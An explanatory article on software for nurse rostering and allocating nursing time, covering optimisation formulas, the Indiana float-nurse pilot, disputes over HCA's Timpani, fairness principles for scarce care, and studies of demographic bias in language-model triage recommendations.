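Scheduling software saves managers time, and in one US pilot it reduced the number of understaffed shifts. Nurses who work under another system say that they were given six shifts in a row and that an intensive-care unit was left badly short of staff. The main figures for both systems cover shifts, hours and money, so they provide little information about patients.

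Hospitals plan nursing time in three steps. Weeks ahead, a manager writes a roster of who works which shifts. A day or two before each shift, and sometimes during it, a supervisor decides how many nurses each ward needs, and may call someone in, send someone home or move a float nurse. When the shift starts, a senior nurse divides the patients among the nurses on the ward. If the roster is one nurse short and the supervisor can't find a float nurse, each nurse on that ward gets more patients.

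### How software writes a roster

A common method is integer programming, which means optimising over quantities that must be whole numbers. Here they are mostly yes-or-no choices: *x* is 1 if nurse *n* works shift *s* on day *d*, and 0 if not. The software chooses them to get the smallest value of

$$\sum_{n,d,s} c_{nds}\,x_{nds} + \alpha \sum_{d,s} u_{ds} + \beta F$$

The cost *c* covers wages, plus a penalty if the nurse asked not to work that shift. The shortfall *u* is the number of nurses missing from a shift. *F* is the largest number of unpopular shifts, such as nights and weekends, that any one nurse gets. The hospital sets the weights α and β, which determine how much shortfalls and unfairness count relative to cost.

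The roster also has to obey rules such as these, where *R* is the number of nurses the hospital requires on a shift:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\textstyle\sum_n x_{nds} + u_{ds} \ge R_{ds} && \text{(coverage)}\\
&\textstyle\sum_s x_{nds} \le 1 && \text{(one shift a day)}\\
&x_{n,d,\text{night}} + x_{n,d+1,\text{day}} \le 1 && \text{(rest after a night)}\\
&\textstyle\sum_{k=0}^{5}\sum_s x_{n,d+k,s} \le 5 && \text{(no six days in a row)}\\
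&\textstyle\sum_{\text{unpopular } d,s} x_{nds} \le F && \text{(fair shares)}
\end{aligned}$$

With 35 nurses, 28 days and three shifts a day, there are 2,940 yes-or-no choices and about 10⁸⁸⁵ ways to make them, far too many to check. The software starts with a version of the problem in which a nurse can work a fraction of a shift, such as 0.4. This version is easy to solve, and no real roster can be better than its solution. The software then fixes one choice as yes or no, solves again, and abandons any line of search that can't beat the best real roster it has found so far.

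The fairness term can change a roster substantially. Suppose four nurses must cover eight nights, and three of them have asked for no nights. If each broken request adds 1 to the penalty and β is zero, the software gives the fourth nurse all eight nights and breaks no requests. Sharing the nights equally breaks six requests. The total penalty is 8β for the first roster and 6 + 2β for the second, so the software switches to equal shares once β is above 1. Someone at the hospital has to choose β, and the nurses may never learn its value.

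For *Integrating Nurse Preferences Into AI-Based Scheduling Systems* (2025), Renggli, Gerlach and colleagues held focus groups with 21 Swiss nurses, supervisors and temporary staff. Eighteen stressed fairness and participation, and 16 wanted flexibility, such as swapping shifts or choosing their own. Thirteen thought AI could make scheduling fairer or more efficient, while eight worried about its reliability and the loss of human oversight. The participants were volunteers, so these proportions may not hold for nurses in general.

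A fairness term can distribute night shifts fairly, but it doesn't give nurses a say in the scheduling rules. Renggli and colleagues cite a study of software that let employees take part in scheduling. They gained more control over their schedules and slept better, but their psychological distress and work-home conflicts did not change.

### Moving one nurse between wards

A roster can be fair to every nurse and still leave a ward short of nurses when patient numbers change. Suppose ward A has 24 patients and four nurses, ward B has 15 patients and three nurses, and a supervisor moves one nurse from B to A.

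| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients per nurse on ward A | 6 | 4.8 |
| Patients per nurse on ward B | 5 | 7.5 |
| Patients per nurse across both wards | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Caseload of the average patient's nurse | 5.6 | 5.8 |

The move cuts Ward A's patients per nurse by a fifth and leaves the combined ratio unchanged, because there are still 39 patients and seven nurses. But the average patient is worse off. Each of A's 24 patients now shares a nurse with 1.2 fewer people, a total gain of 28.8, while each of B's 15 patients shares a nurse with 2.5 more, a total loss of 37.5. The move could still be right if A's patients are sicker, provided an extra patient per nurse harms them at least 30% more than it harms B's.

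With a limit of five patients per nurse, the number of wards over the limit is one both before and after the move, so counting understaffed wards would not reveal the loss. An agent whose objective covered only ward A would make the move every time.

### Sharing ten nurses among six hospitals

Indiana University Health, which runs 16 hospitals, has tried moving nurses between hospitals as well as between wards. *Delta Coverage* (Helm, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes a six-week pilot in May and June 2023 in which software helped send ten float nurses to whichever of six hospitals needed them. Two of the researchers work for the hospital group.

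Every Monday, the software drew up an on-call list for a week about two weeks away. At 4 a.m. each day, it updated its forecasts and recommended which nurses to send where the next day. A manager made the final decisions.

The simplest way to forecast patient numbers is to take today's total, add the expected arrivals, subtract the expected discharges, and repeat for each later day. But an error on one day carries over into every day after it. The Indiana model instead predicts the total change between today and each future day, so an error in one day's forecast does not affect the others.

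The model also forecasts all the hospitals together, because a flu outbreak can fill several at once. Suppose two hospitals share one float nurse, and each has a 30% chance of being a nurse short tomorrow. If their shortages are unrelated, the chance that both will be short is 9%. If the same outbreak drives both, that chance could be as high as 30%, and the nurse can help only one of them. The software generates many possible futures from the forecast and searches for the on-call list that works best across all of them.

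Understaffing fell by 17%, which Helm and colleagues project would mean 340 fewer understaffed shifts a year. They estimate that ten extra nurses who each stayed at one hospital would have reduced it by 4%, so most of the improvement came from being able to move nurses between hospitals. The annual figure is a long extrapolation from a six-week pilot that didn't cover a winter. At that rate, the pilot itself would have had only about 39 fewer understaffed shifts.

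The best evidence for the software itself comes from a few weeks before the pilot, when staff moved nurses without following its recommendations. Understaffing fell by only 1.2%. The researchers calculated that following the recommendations would have cut it by 9.4%, assuming the nurses could have gone wherever the software suggested.

The estimated saving of $2.5 million a year assumes that the hospitals would otherwise have hired travel nurses, who work on temporary contracts at one hospital. The ten nurses cost about $27,000 a week, whereas the 19 travel nurses needed for the same reduction in understaffing would cost at least $76,000. A hospital group that would otherwise have left the shifts short spends $1.4 million a year more, though the better staffing may well be worth the money.

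Chief nurses at some of the hospitals feared that the city hospitals would take most of the shared nurses. The researchers report that this did not happen, and that the two most rural hospitals did well. They measured equality between hospitals with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every hospital gets the same and approaches 1 when one hospital gets everything. The result was 0.29, and they describe anything up to 0.3 as very equitable. That standard is generous, because six hospitals that got 5%, 10%, 14%, 18%, 23% and 30% of the shifts would score 0.28, although one of them got six times as much as another.

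The pilot also had 43% fewer overstaffed shifts than with ten fixed nurses. This reduces waste, but a ward with a spare nurse can cope better when a patient deteriorates, so some of those overstaffed shifts may have been safer for patients. The pilot's main measures do not include patients' health. The group planned to extend the programme to all 300 of its float nurses, which would make it much easier to detect any effect on patients.

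### Work that the record leaves out

Software can also help divide a ward's patients among its nurses. Suppose two nurses share six patients whose care will take 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1 hours. If each takes three patients in neighbouring rooms, one nurse could have 12 hours of work and the other six. Software that minimises the heavier workload would give each nurse nine hours.

An even split depends on accurate estimates of how long each patient's care will take. If one patient's frightened family needs an hour and a half of a nurse's time that the record doesn't include, that nurse has 10.5 hours of work, but the software still shows a perfect balance. Time spent teaching a patient to inject insulin or calming someone who is confused can also go unrecorded.

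In a 2024 survey of more than 2,300 nurses by National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, about half said their employer used software to calculate acuity from patients' records. Roughly two-thirds of those nurses said the software's scores differed from their own judgement because it missed patients' emotional needs or their need for teaching. The union campaigns against such software, and nurses with complaints may have been more likely to respond. But one would expect a score based on records to miss such needs.

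Managers can reply that a score calculated from records takes no extra nursing time and is harder to inflate than one nurses calculate by hand, although a ward could still raise it by charting more. To find out how serious the omissions are, a hospital could ask nurses to estimate the workload on a sample of shifts and compare their estimates with the software's. If the gaps are concentrated on a few wards, as they were with the English workload model, the hospital could correct for them when it assigns float nurses.

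An even split can also become uneven during the shift. In Wells and Park's report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, a fictional nurse has just gone in to check on one patient when a "virtual nurse" sends her to another who might fall. She never learns the virtual nurse's name or location. The alert may prevent a fall, but the first patient and everyone else on her list have to wait.

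### HCA's Timpani

The most disputed nurse scheduler is Timpani, which HCA Healthcare, the largest US hospital company, developed with the data company Palantir. HCA launched it at nine sites in 2023. *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care*, Justice's article for the American Medical Association, reports that it is in nearly 80 hospitals. By November 2026 it was in more than 130, according to the company's figure in *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by El Financiero. That is about two-thirds of HCA's hospitals.

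The scheduling system Timpani combines forecasts of patient numbers with each nurse's skills and preferences. According to HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025), it runs millions of scenarios to find the best schedule for a unit, including a suitable mix of experienced and newer nurses. The company reports that Timpani met 98% of nurses' requests for days off.

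HCA also claims large time savings for managers. Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses' schedules* reports an early claim that the time spent writing schedules fell from 10–20 hours a month to one. Schlosser, an HCA executive, gives a more modest figure of two to three hours per scheduling cycle in *HCA Healthcare's strategic approach to scaling artificial intelligence* (2026), for a tool that is evidently Timpani. Either figure would free a useful amount of time, and one HCA nursing director says she spends the time she saves with staff and patients.

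Union nurses gave Wells and Park a very different account. They said Timpani had scheduled people for six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive-care unit seriously understaffed, according to a summary by 格隆汇 (Gelonghui, 2026), a Chinese news service.

These complaints are compatible with HCA's 98%. On a unit where 50 nurses each ask for four days off, a 98% success rate leaves four refusals, and all four could fall on the same nurse. Working six shifts in a row also wouldn't lower the percentage if the nurse had not asked for any of those days off.

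A scheduler that treats "no six days in a row" as a strict rule can't produce a roster that breaks it. If Timpani produced one, the hospital may not have entered the rule, or may have allowed the software to break it for a penalty. For example, if the penalty is 10 points for an empty post and 4 for a sixth consecutive shift, the software will assign the sixth shift whenever nobody else is available. The software would then be working as configured, and the nurse would be exhausted because of the penalties somebody chose.

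The nurses' reports show what can go wrong but not how often, and managers who write rosters by hand make bad ones too. HCA could use its own records to compare the two methods by counting long runs of shifts, refused requests and understaffed shifts before and after each hospital adopted Timpani.

The effect on patients matters more. HCA's chief clinical officer, Michael Cuffe, told Justice that the company can expand a pilot with confidence once it sees "with absolute statistical certainty" that the pilot improves care. Yet neither that article nor HCA's own gives any results for patients under Timpani. Because HCA introduced the software in waves, researchers could compare falls, infections and deaths at hospitals that already had it with those at hospitals still waiting for it. They could also include the units that supplied float nurses.

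### Who can change the schedule?

HCA and the union disagree about who makes staffing decisions. National Nurses United's *Union nurses to protest Palantir and HCA collaboration at Frist Gala* (2026) claims that Timpani moves these decisions from local managers to a central office in Nashville. The union also says HCA hospitals refused to tell nurses more about their work with Palantir. A spokesperson for an HCA hospital told 828newsNOW, a local news site in North Carolina, that nurse leaders use the tool as a resource and that it "does not make scheduling decisions or use patient data".

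The second half of that statement is hard to reconcile with a tool that forecasts patient demand, unless it means that Timpani uses only patient totals and not individual records. The first half could be technically true but mean little in practice. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the software generates the schedule and a manager reviews it. If the whole job takes an hour a month for a unit of 30 nurses, the manager has two minutes to check each nurse's monthly schedule. Software could flag the schedules that most need attention, but a manager who spends one hour instead of 20 can't be checking each one closely.

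A nurse with a bad roster needs someone who has the authority and time to change it. A formal right to override the roster does not help if her manager and the Nashville office each refer her to the other.

### What hospitals do with the time and flexibility

WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) reports that nurses from HCA hospitals planned to protest in Tampa on 2 December 2026, claiming that the company aims to cut staff. The sources here do not prove this, but the roster formula shows how software could hide such a cut, because the required number of nurses, *R*, is an input. If a hospital lowers *R* from six to five, the software fills all five posts and reports no shortfall.

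Managers can fairly answer that a fixed number of nurses is wasteful when patient numbers vary, and that better forecasts let them move nurses from quiet shifts to busy ones. How persuasive this is depends partly on why wards are short of nurses. Helm and colleagues cite a projected US deficit of half a million nurses by 2030, and if the shortage is real, sharing the available nurses well is very valuable. But Wells and Park call the shortage a myth, and National Nurses United says HCA has plenty of money to hire more nurses. If the union is right, efficient scheduling may mainly help a hospital get by with fewer nurses than it could afford. A hospital could reassure its staff by publishing *R* for each ward and explaining any reduction.

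Some nurses have sought protection in their contracts. Nearly 15,000 nurses at three New York hospital systems went on strike in January 2026, and by their union's account the agreements that ended the strike included safeguards on AI. In July, the union blamed AI for the layoff of 12 nurses at Montefiore, one of the three systems, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026). That dispute was about jobs rather than rosters, but it helps explain why nurses doubt that hospitals will use any time they save for patient care.

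The unions want a say in the use of AI as well as safeguards. In a statement quoted by 404 Media, Michelle Gutierrez Vo, a president of the California Nurses Association, called for workers and unions to help decide "whether and how AI is deployed in the workplace". Managers might object that this would let a union block a tool that helps patients, but it would also involve the people most likely to notice that a roster is unworkable before a ward has to use it.

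### Nursing shifts on gig apps

Hospitals and nursing homes can also fill gaps through apps on which nurses take single shifts. *Uber for Nursing Part II*, a report by the AI Now Institute (2026), names Clipboard Health, ShiftKey, CareRev and IntelyCare as the main companies. The ten most prominent platforms have raised about $1.4 billion. The institute warns that the platforms use AI to set pay and monitor nurses' performance, and that they are lobbying US states to loosen staffing rules.

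An app may be the quickest way for a manager to fill an empty shift tonight and keep patients safe, and some nurses like to choose when they work. But the app moves the financial risk of a quiet week from the hospital to the nurse. Indiana's float nurses had full-time jobs, got notice before they travelled, and apparently earned about 75% more than nurses based on one unit. A gig nurse may not know where she will work next week or what she will earn. In Proof News' *Nurses Bid for Shifts on AI-Powered Gig Apps*, Katie Wells, who co-wrote the report on Timpani, said that worse jobs are a bigger threat to care workers than job losses. The app companies did not respond to Proof News.

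Permanent staff may also lose time with their own patients, because a nurse on her first shift at a hospital has to ask them where the equipment is and how the record system works. A count of filled shifts would be the same whether she or a nurse with ten years on the ward worked the shift.

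## Which principles of fair allocation can be written into an objective?

Suppose a nurse has a spare hour and three patients who could benefit from it. The hour would lower each patient's risk of dying in hospital by a different amount, and their life expectancies if they survive also differ. The figures are invented.

| Patient | Risk of death without the hour | Risk with it | Reduction | Years of life expected after survival |
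| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40% | 35% | 5 points | 20 |
| B | 20% | 8% | 12 points | 5 |
| C | 10% | 3% | 7 points | 55 |

The nurse should go to B to save the most lives, to C to save the most years of life, and to A if the sickest patient comes first. C gains 3.85 years on average (7% of 55), compared with 1 year for A and 0.6 for B. Someone has to decide what the software should maximise, because the predictions are already perfect and so better ones can't settle the matter.

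### Eight principles and their faults

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, assess eight principles for allocating organs, vaccines and other scarce treatments. They reject the idea that "medical need" alone can settle such choices. Doctors can estimate a patient's prognosis, but how much the prognosis should count is an ethical question.

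| Aim | Principle | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat people equally | Lottery | Include |
| Treat people equally | First come, first served | Exclude |
| Favour the worst off | Sickest first | Exclude |
| Favour the worst off | Youngest first | Include |
| Maximise total benefit | Save the most lives | Include |
| Maximise total benefit | Save the most years of life | Include |
| Promote or reward social usefulness | Priority to people who will help others | Include only in some public health emergencies |
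| Promote or reward social usefulness | Priority to people who have helped others | Include only for irreplaceable people who suffered serious losses |

The verdicts depend on a distinction between insufficient principles and flawed ones. An insufficient principle ignores something that matters, but it can still be part of a larger system. A lottery is insufficient because it gives someone who could gain four months the same chance as someone who could gain 40 years. A flawed principle lets something irrelevant affect the decision. First come, first served is flawed because it favours people who are well informed, travel quickly and don't have to arrange childcare before they queue. On a ward, it would favour patients who can use the call bell over those who are too confused or drowsy to use it.

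The public may not favour lotteries. Participants in the deliberative study *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?* rejected a lottery and preferred first come, first served, but then worried that people with better access to the hospital would get there sooner. Lotteries are rare in health care, although *Lottery or Triage?* reports that Oregon once used one to allocate places in Medicaid, a public insurance programme.

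Persad and colleagues object more strongly to "sickest first". It ignores how much a patient would gain from treatment, and it passes over people with slowly worsening diseases who may later be worse off. It also rewards exaggeration. Some transplant centres misrepresented how ill their patients were to get them organs.

Their own proposal, the complete lives system, combines the principles marked "include" and gives the highest priority to people aged roughly 15 to 40. They respond to the charge of age discrimination by saying that everyone who is 65 was once 25. But they designed the system for life-saving treatments that are always scarce, and they say that applying it to health care as a whole would be premature. A hospital that used it to allocate nursing time would go well beyond their argument.

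### Turning the principles into formulas

Several of these principles fit a weighted version of Ferzana's allocation formula. Let *b* be the reduction in a patient's risk of death from the full hour, *x* the share of the hour that the patient gets, and *w* a weight. The software chooses

$$\max_x \sum_i w_i\,b_i\,x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i \le 1$$

The formula counts lives saved if every weight is 1, and years of life saved if each weight is the patient's remaining years of life. Setting the weight to the patient's risk without help, *r*, or a power of it, favours sicker patients. Ferzana's simulation used a severity weight of this kind. Other principles need a different formula, an added constraint or a random draw.

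| Rule | How the software applies it | Who gets the hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of lives saved | *w* = 1 | B |
| Sum of life-years saved | *w* = years of life expected | C |
| Benefit weighted by risk | *w* = *r* | B |
| Benefit weighted by risk squared | *w* = *r*² | A |
| Maximin | Makes the lowest chance of survival as high as possible | A |
| Lottery | Gives each patient a one-in-three chance | Anyone |
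| First come, first served | Picks the earliest request | Whoever asked first |
| Guaranteed minimum | Gives everyone 10 minutes and the rest to whoever gains most | B gets 40 minutes, A and C get 10 each |

Suppose patient A has a risk of 0.4 and a benefit of 5, and patient B has a risk of 0.2 and a benefit of 12. If benefit is multiplied by risk, B ranks first, with a score of 2.4 to A's 2.0. If it is multiplied by risk squared, A ranks first, with 0.8 to B's 0.48. The ranking switches when the exponent on risk passes about 1.26, and no medical study can show whether 1.2 or 1.3 is the right exponent.

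A small error in an estimate can affect the allocation as much as the choice of values. If the software weights life-years by risk, A scores 0.400 and C scores 0.385, so A gets the hour. If A's life expectancy were estimated at 19 years instead of 20, C would get it.

"Priority to the worst off" is also ambiguous, because each of the three patients could be the worst off by some reasonable definition. A has the lowest chance of survival. B has the fewest expected years left without the hour, at 4 compared with 12 for A and 49.5 for C. If C is the youngest, C has had the least life so far.

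To write a formula, a hospital has to answer questions that written guidance can leave open. *An ethical analysis of clinical triage protocols and decision-making frameworks* points out that pandemic protocols appealed to "utility" without settling whether all years of life should count equally. A hospital could instead describe its principles to a language model and let it weigh them, but nobody would know how much weight each principle received.

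### Putting benefit first in a pandemic

Early in the pandemic, Emanuel, Persad and colleagues argued in *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* that hospitals should put maximising benefits first, by trying to save as many patients as possible who would then have a reasonable life expectancy. They recommended comparing years of life only between patients with similar chances of survival, and choosing at random between patients with similar prognoses. They also recommended giving health workers priority because other patients depend on them.

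Software could follow these steps in order, but someone has to define "similar". Suppose it compares how much the nurse's hour reduces each patient's risk. If reductions within 4 points of each other count as similar, B gets the hour outright. If the margin is 5 points, B and C tie, and C gets the hour because C has more years to live.

Emanuel and colleagues left quality of life out of the calculation, partly because including it would raise ethical and legal problems. Quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) weight each year of life by a measure of health. Persad and colleagues report that a scale used in the UK counts a year with moderately impaired mobility as 0.85 of a healthy year. If two patients differed only in that one used a wheelchair, software that maximised QALYs would always choose the other. But someone who has adapted to using a wheelchair may value another year of life just as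 much.

In the US, Alabama's 2010 emergency plan suggested that people with severe intellectual disabilities "may be poor candidates for ventilator support", and advocates filed a complaint in March 2020, according to *Discrimination and Bias in State Triage Protocols Toward Populations With Intellectual Disabilities*. Plans in Alaska, Arkansas and Michigan gave lower priority to some patients with severe long-term illness, such as those dependent on dialysis, according to *Triage Procedures for Critical Care Resource Allocation During Scarcity*.

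A 2024 rule from the US health department, HHS, bars hospitals that receive federal money from denying people care by using a measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability. The rule's ban on discrimination in medical treatment also applies in emergencies. For software, the rule is a hard constraint that no gain to other patients can outweigh. A hospital can still withhold a treatment that would not work. In September 2026 a court struck out the rule's provisions on community integration, according to DREDF, a disability rights organisation. Those provisions concern where disabled people live and receive services, so the provisions on treatment and the value of life appear to remain in force.

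A rule can also disadvantage disabled people without mentioning disability. *Valuing lives* gives the example of ranking patients by how long they will need a ventilator, since some disabled people need more time to get the same benefit. The c-mu rule, which favours quick jobs, has the same problem. If a nurse needs 90 minutes instead of 60 to help a patient who communicates slowly, that patient's benefit per minute falls by a third. It is unclear from case law whether such a criterion is legal.

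### Race and the accuracy of the score

In spring 2020, six hospitals in the Boston area scored their intensive-care patients in case ventilators ran out, which never happened. The score combined current organ failure with long-term prognosis. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) found that the score put 15.2% of Black patients in the lowest priority group, compared with 8.1% of other patients. Only 12 Black patients were in that group, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

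The researchers then simulated shortages among the 244 patients who had been on ventilators, assuming that anyone who went without one would die. When they were 30 ventilators short, allocating by score led to 8 extra deaths and allocating by lottery led to 23. When they were 140 short, the figures were 76 and 88, a difference that could be due to chance. The lottery treated everyone equally but did not consistently help any racial group, so it did not make the outcome clearly fairer by race.

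Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, examined the records of 111,885 intensive-care stays and found that the organ failure score used in many US emergency plans overstated Black patients' risk of death. In one plan's top priority group, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of White patients. The researchers estimate that in a severe shortage, this plan would wrongly give low priority to 15.6% of Black patients.

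That estimate is probably too high. The researchers relaxed the cut-off for Black patients until the average risk of everyone above it was equal for both races. But a cut-off matters most to the patients near it, and the gap was relatively smaller in the next group down, where 10.9% of Black patients and 12.4% of White patients died.

A hospital can correct a biased score without changing its objective, because better estimates also help it save more lives. But if past disadvantage has made one group sicker, even a perfectly accurate score will rank that group lower whenever the rule favours patients likely to survive. To change that, the hospital needs a different objective or an added constraint. Miller and colleagues describe one such constraint, called a reserve system. It sets aside some beds for certain categories of patients, such as those from disadvantaged areas, and ranks patients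 only within each category.

The direction of the bias also depends on the allocation rule. On a ward where nurses are sent to the patients at highest risk, Black patients would get more attention if the score overstated their risk.

### The price of fairness

Fairness rules usually reduce the total benefit. The price of fairness is the largest total possible without a fairness rule divided by the largest total possible with it. Suppose the benefit of the nurse's attention is proportional to its length. Giving B the whole hour prevents 12 deaths per hundred such hours. Guaranteeing everyone ten minutes prevents 10, so the price of that guarantee is 1.2. A lottery prevents 8, so its price is 1.5.

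The price can be much higher when software knows less about one group than another. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, compare several rules for this situation:

- **Max-min fairness** makes the average benefit of the group that gains least as large as possible.
- **Equal opportunity** requires that, among the people who would benefit, the same share of each group gets the resource.
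- **Proportional fairness** makes the product of the groups' benefits as large as possible, adjusted for group size.

In symbols, proportional fairness chooses

$$\max \sum_i p_i \log u_i$$

where *p* is a group's share of the population and *u* is its average benefit. If any group got nothing, its logarithm would be minus infinity, so the rule never leaves a group out entirely.

In an invented example, a hospital system can make 100 extra visits to patients in two groups of 4,000 each, and 200 patients in each group would benefit from one. The first group has good records, so software can find patients in it with a 50% chance of benefiting. The second group's records are so poor that every patient in it seems to have the same 5% chance.

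| Rule | Visits to the well-documented group | Visits to the other group | Patients who benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest total benefit | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Max-min fairness or equal opportunity | 9 | 91 | 9 |
| Proportional fairness | 50 | 50 | 27 or 28 |

The first rule gives the second group nothing, although its members need help as often as those in the first. Max-min fairness and equal opportunity send most visits (91) to people the software can't tell apart, and about 86 of those visits help nobody. Bachmat and Livni Navon show that these two rules can reduce the total to an arbitrarily small fraction of the largest possible total. With two groups of equal size and accurate probabilities, proportional fairness always keeps at least half of it.

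They also propose a milder form of equal opportunity, which compares each group's benefit with the most it could have gained if it had received every visit. In this example, it also splits the visits equally. With *m* groups, it guarantees at least 1/*m* of the largest total, which is weak for a hospital that wants to protect ten groups.

Much of the loss in the example comes from poor records. A hospital might do better to use some of its visits to assess patients in the second group and find those who need help.

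### How attention differs from a ventilator

Emanuel and colleagues expected that in a pandemic, US hospitals would run short of trained staff before they ran short of ventilators. California required one respiratory therapist for every four ventilated patients, and at that ratio the country's therapists could care for at most 100,000 patients a day.

Two patients can't each have half a ventilator, so equal treatment can only mean an equal chance of getting one. A nurse can split an hour, and sometimes everyone gains if she does. Suppose the benefit grows with the square root of the time, so the first few minutes help most. Giving A, B and C twenty minutes each would then prevent about 14 deaths per hundred such hours, compared with 12 if B got the whole hour. The split that prevents the most deaths gives B about 40 minutes, C 13 and A 7. In other cases splitting wastes time, because the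 nurse has to walk between rooms and some tasks are useless if left half done.

Averbakh, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Fair Online Resource Allocation with Indivisible Units*, study how large a minimum share an organisation can guarantee when requests arrive one at a time and it has to answer each before seeing the next. Their model has a fixed stock of units, which on a ward could be ten-minute visits. Each group *i* has a priority weight *β* of up to 1, and the rule must satisfy

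$$\mathbb{E}[\text{units received}_i] \ge \alpha\,\beta_i\,\mathbb{E}[\text{units requested}_i]$$

*R* is the expected demand, weighted by priority, divided by the supply. The best guarantee possible in every case is α = 1/(1 + *R*). When weighted demand equals supply, the top-priority group gets at least half of what it asks for on average, and a group with a weight of 0.6 gets at least 30%. If requests follow the same pattern throughout the period, the top group's guarantee rises to 63%. Rules that must either meet each request in full or refuse it can't match these guarantees, so it helps if a nurse can offer 10 minutes to someone who asked for 20.

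The guarantee covers a group's average over many periods. That suits a food bank, one of the researchers' examples, because the same families may return for months. But a patient who stays three nights could get nothing, even if the group received its share.

Nursing time is also renewed every hour, which weakens one objection to "sickest first". Persad and colleagues accept that the principle makes sense when scarcity is temporary. If A gets this hour, B may be able to have the next one, provided that the delay does no lasting harm. But an objective that looks at only one hour at a time can pass over the same people again and again. If the figures stay the same, B gets all twelve hours of a shift. To prevent this, a hospital could set a minimum, *m*, for the whole shift:

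$$\sum_{t=1}^{12} x_{it} \ge m \quad \text{for every patient } i$$

Checking that staff met this minimum would be difficult. Hospitals record which patients had a ventilator, but rarely how many minutes a nurse spent with each one. Location badges could measure how long a nurse was in a room but not what the nurse did there, and staff may not want their employer to track them.

### Loyalty to the patient in the room

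Some clinicians object to ranking their own patients at all. The American Medical Association's ethical principles, quoted in Jonsen and Edwards's *Resource Allocation*, tell doctors to give each patient "a full measure of service and devotion". In 1984 the doctor Norman Levinsky argued that doctors must do everything they believe may benefit a patient, regardless of the cost to society. A patient can hardly trust a doctor who may be withholding treatment for someone else's sake. Peter Ubel, a doctor who also writes on ethics, has defended some bedside rationing, partly because no general policy can anticipate every case.

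Levinsky's argument is strongest when a doctor would be saving money for an insurer. It gives less guidance to a nurse with five patients, because she owes all five the same loyalty and any time she spends with one is time away from the others.

Hospitals can separate the job of allocating care from the job of advocating for a patient. Many pandemic plans gave allocation decisions to a triage officer who was not treating any of the patients, so that the patients' own doctors could still argue for them. Ward software could similarly make the allocations, with nurses free to challenge them. But patients with persistent nurses would then tend to get more, and loyalty can lead staff to exaggerate, as it may have done at the transplant centres.

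### Promises, dignity and reasons

Suppose the nurse has promised A that she will come back at nine. Software could treat breaking the promise as equal to 3 points of risk. A's claim would then be worth 8 points, but B's is worth 12, so the software would still send her to B. If the software breaks a promise whenever the time could be better used elsewhere, A has little reason to rely on it. A strict rule against breaking promises would be worse, since the nurse would have to return to A even if another patient were in cardiac arrest.

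Dignity is difficult to weigh against survival in an objective. Lying in a wet bed may not make a patient more likely to die in the next hour, so an objective that counts only deaths gives no weight to changing the sheets. Adding a term for dignity would require someone to decide how many wet beds are as bad as one death. It seems better to guarantee a minimum standard, such as help with the toilet within 15 minutes except in an emergency.

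An objective that sums benefits also does not distinguish between refusing something to one patient and taking it away from another. Emanuel and colleagues accept this for ventilators, arguing that doctors may remove one from a patient to save someone with a better prognosis, though they expect some doctors would refuse. A less dramatic example on a ward is a nurse who leaves in the middle of a conversation because the system on her phone has ranked another patient higher.

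People who lose out are also owed reasons. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed an approach called accountability for reasonableness. They start from the fact that reasonable people disagree about the principles and may never agree on the weights, but could still accept a fair process. Their approach has four conditions. The organisation must publish its decisions and the reasons for them. The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant. People must be able to appeal, and the organisation must revise its rules when better arguments or evidence appear. Someone must enforce the other three conditions.

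Persad and colleagues also want allocation systems to be understandable and open to public revision, but add that a fair procedure can't make an unjust rule just. They describe their own system as "not an algorithm, but a framework".

A formula makes it easier to publish a rule. A hospital could state that it weights benefit by risk to the power of 1.2, and patient A's family could work out that he would have got the hour of nursing at 1.3. The hospital would still have to explain why it chose 1.2. Appeals are harder to arrange. The hour is over long before anyone can hear an appeal, so it could change the rule only for later patients. A's family would also have to know that the nurse went to patient B instead, and normally nobody tells them.

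## How do language models ration care when they are asked to?

TriageGO calculates a patient's risk from a fixed list of inputs. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, reads a written description and writes an answer, so any word in the description can affect the result. In tests, these models often ranked the same illness differently when the description of the patient changed, although much of the variation was random. Far fewer studies have tested how they divide beds and nursing hours among several patients.

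### Changing the patient but not the illness

Most of these studies use a swap test. Researchers give a model the same case twice and change only the description of the patient, for example from "59-year-old woman" to "59-year-old man". The symptoms and vital signs stay the same, so any change in the model's answer is due to either the description or chance.

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a swap test in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients. They also directed Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients more often to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health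 assessments, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for other patients.

Human triage staff in Boston tended to rank Black patients as less urgent than similar White patients, so these models made the opposite error. The models' error can also harm patients, because overtriage delays care for others and unnecessary invasive procedures carry risks.

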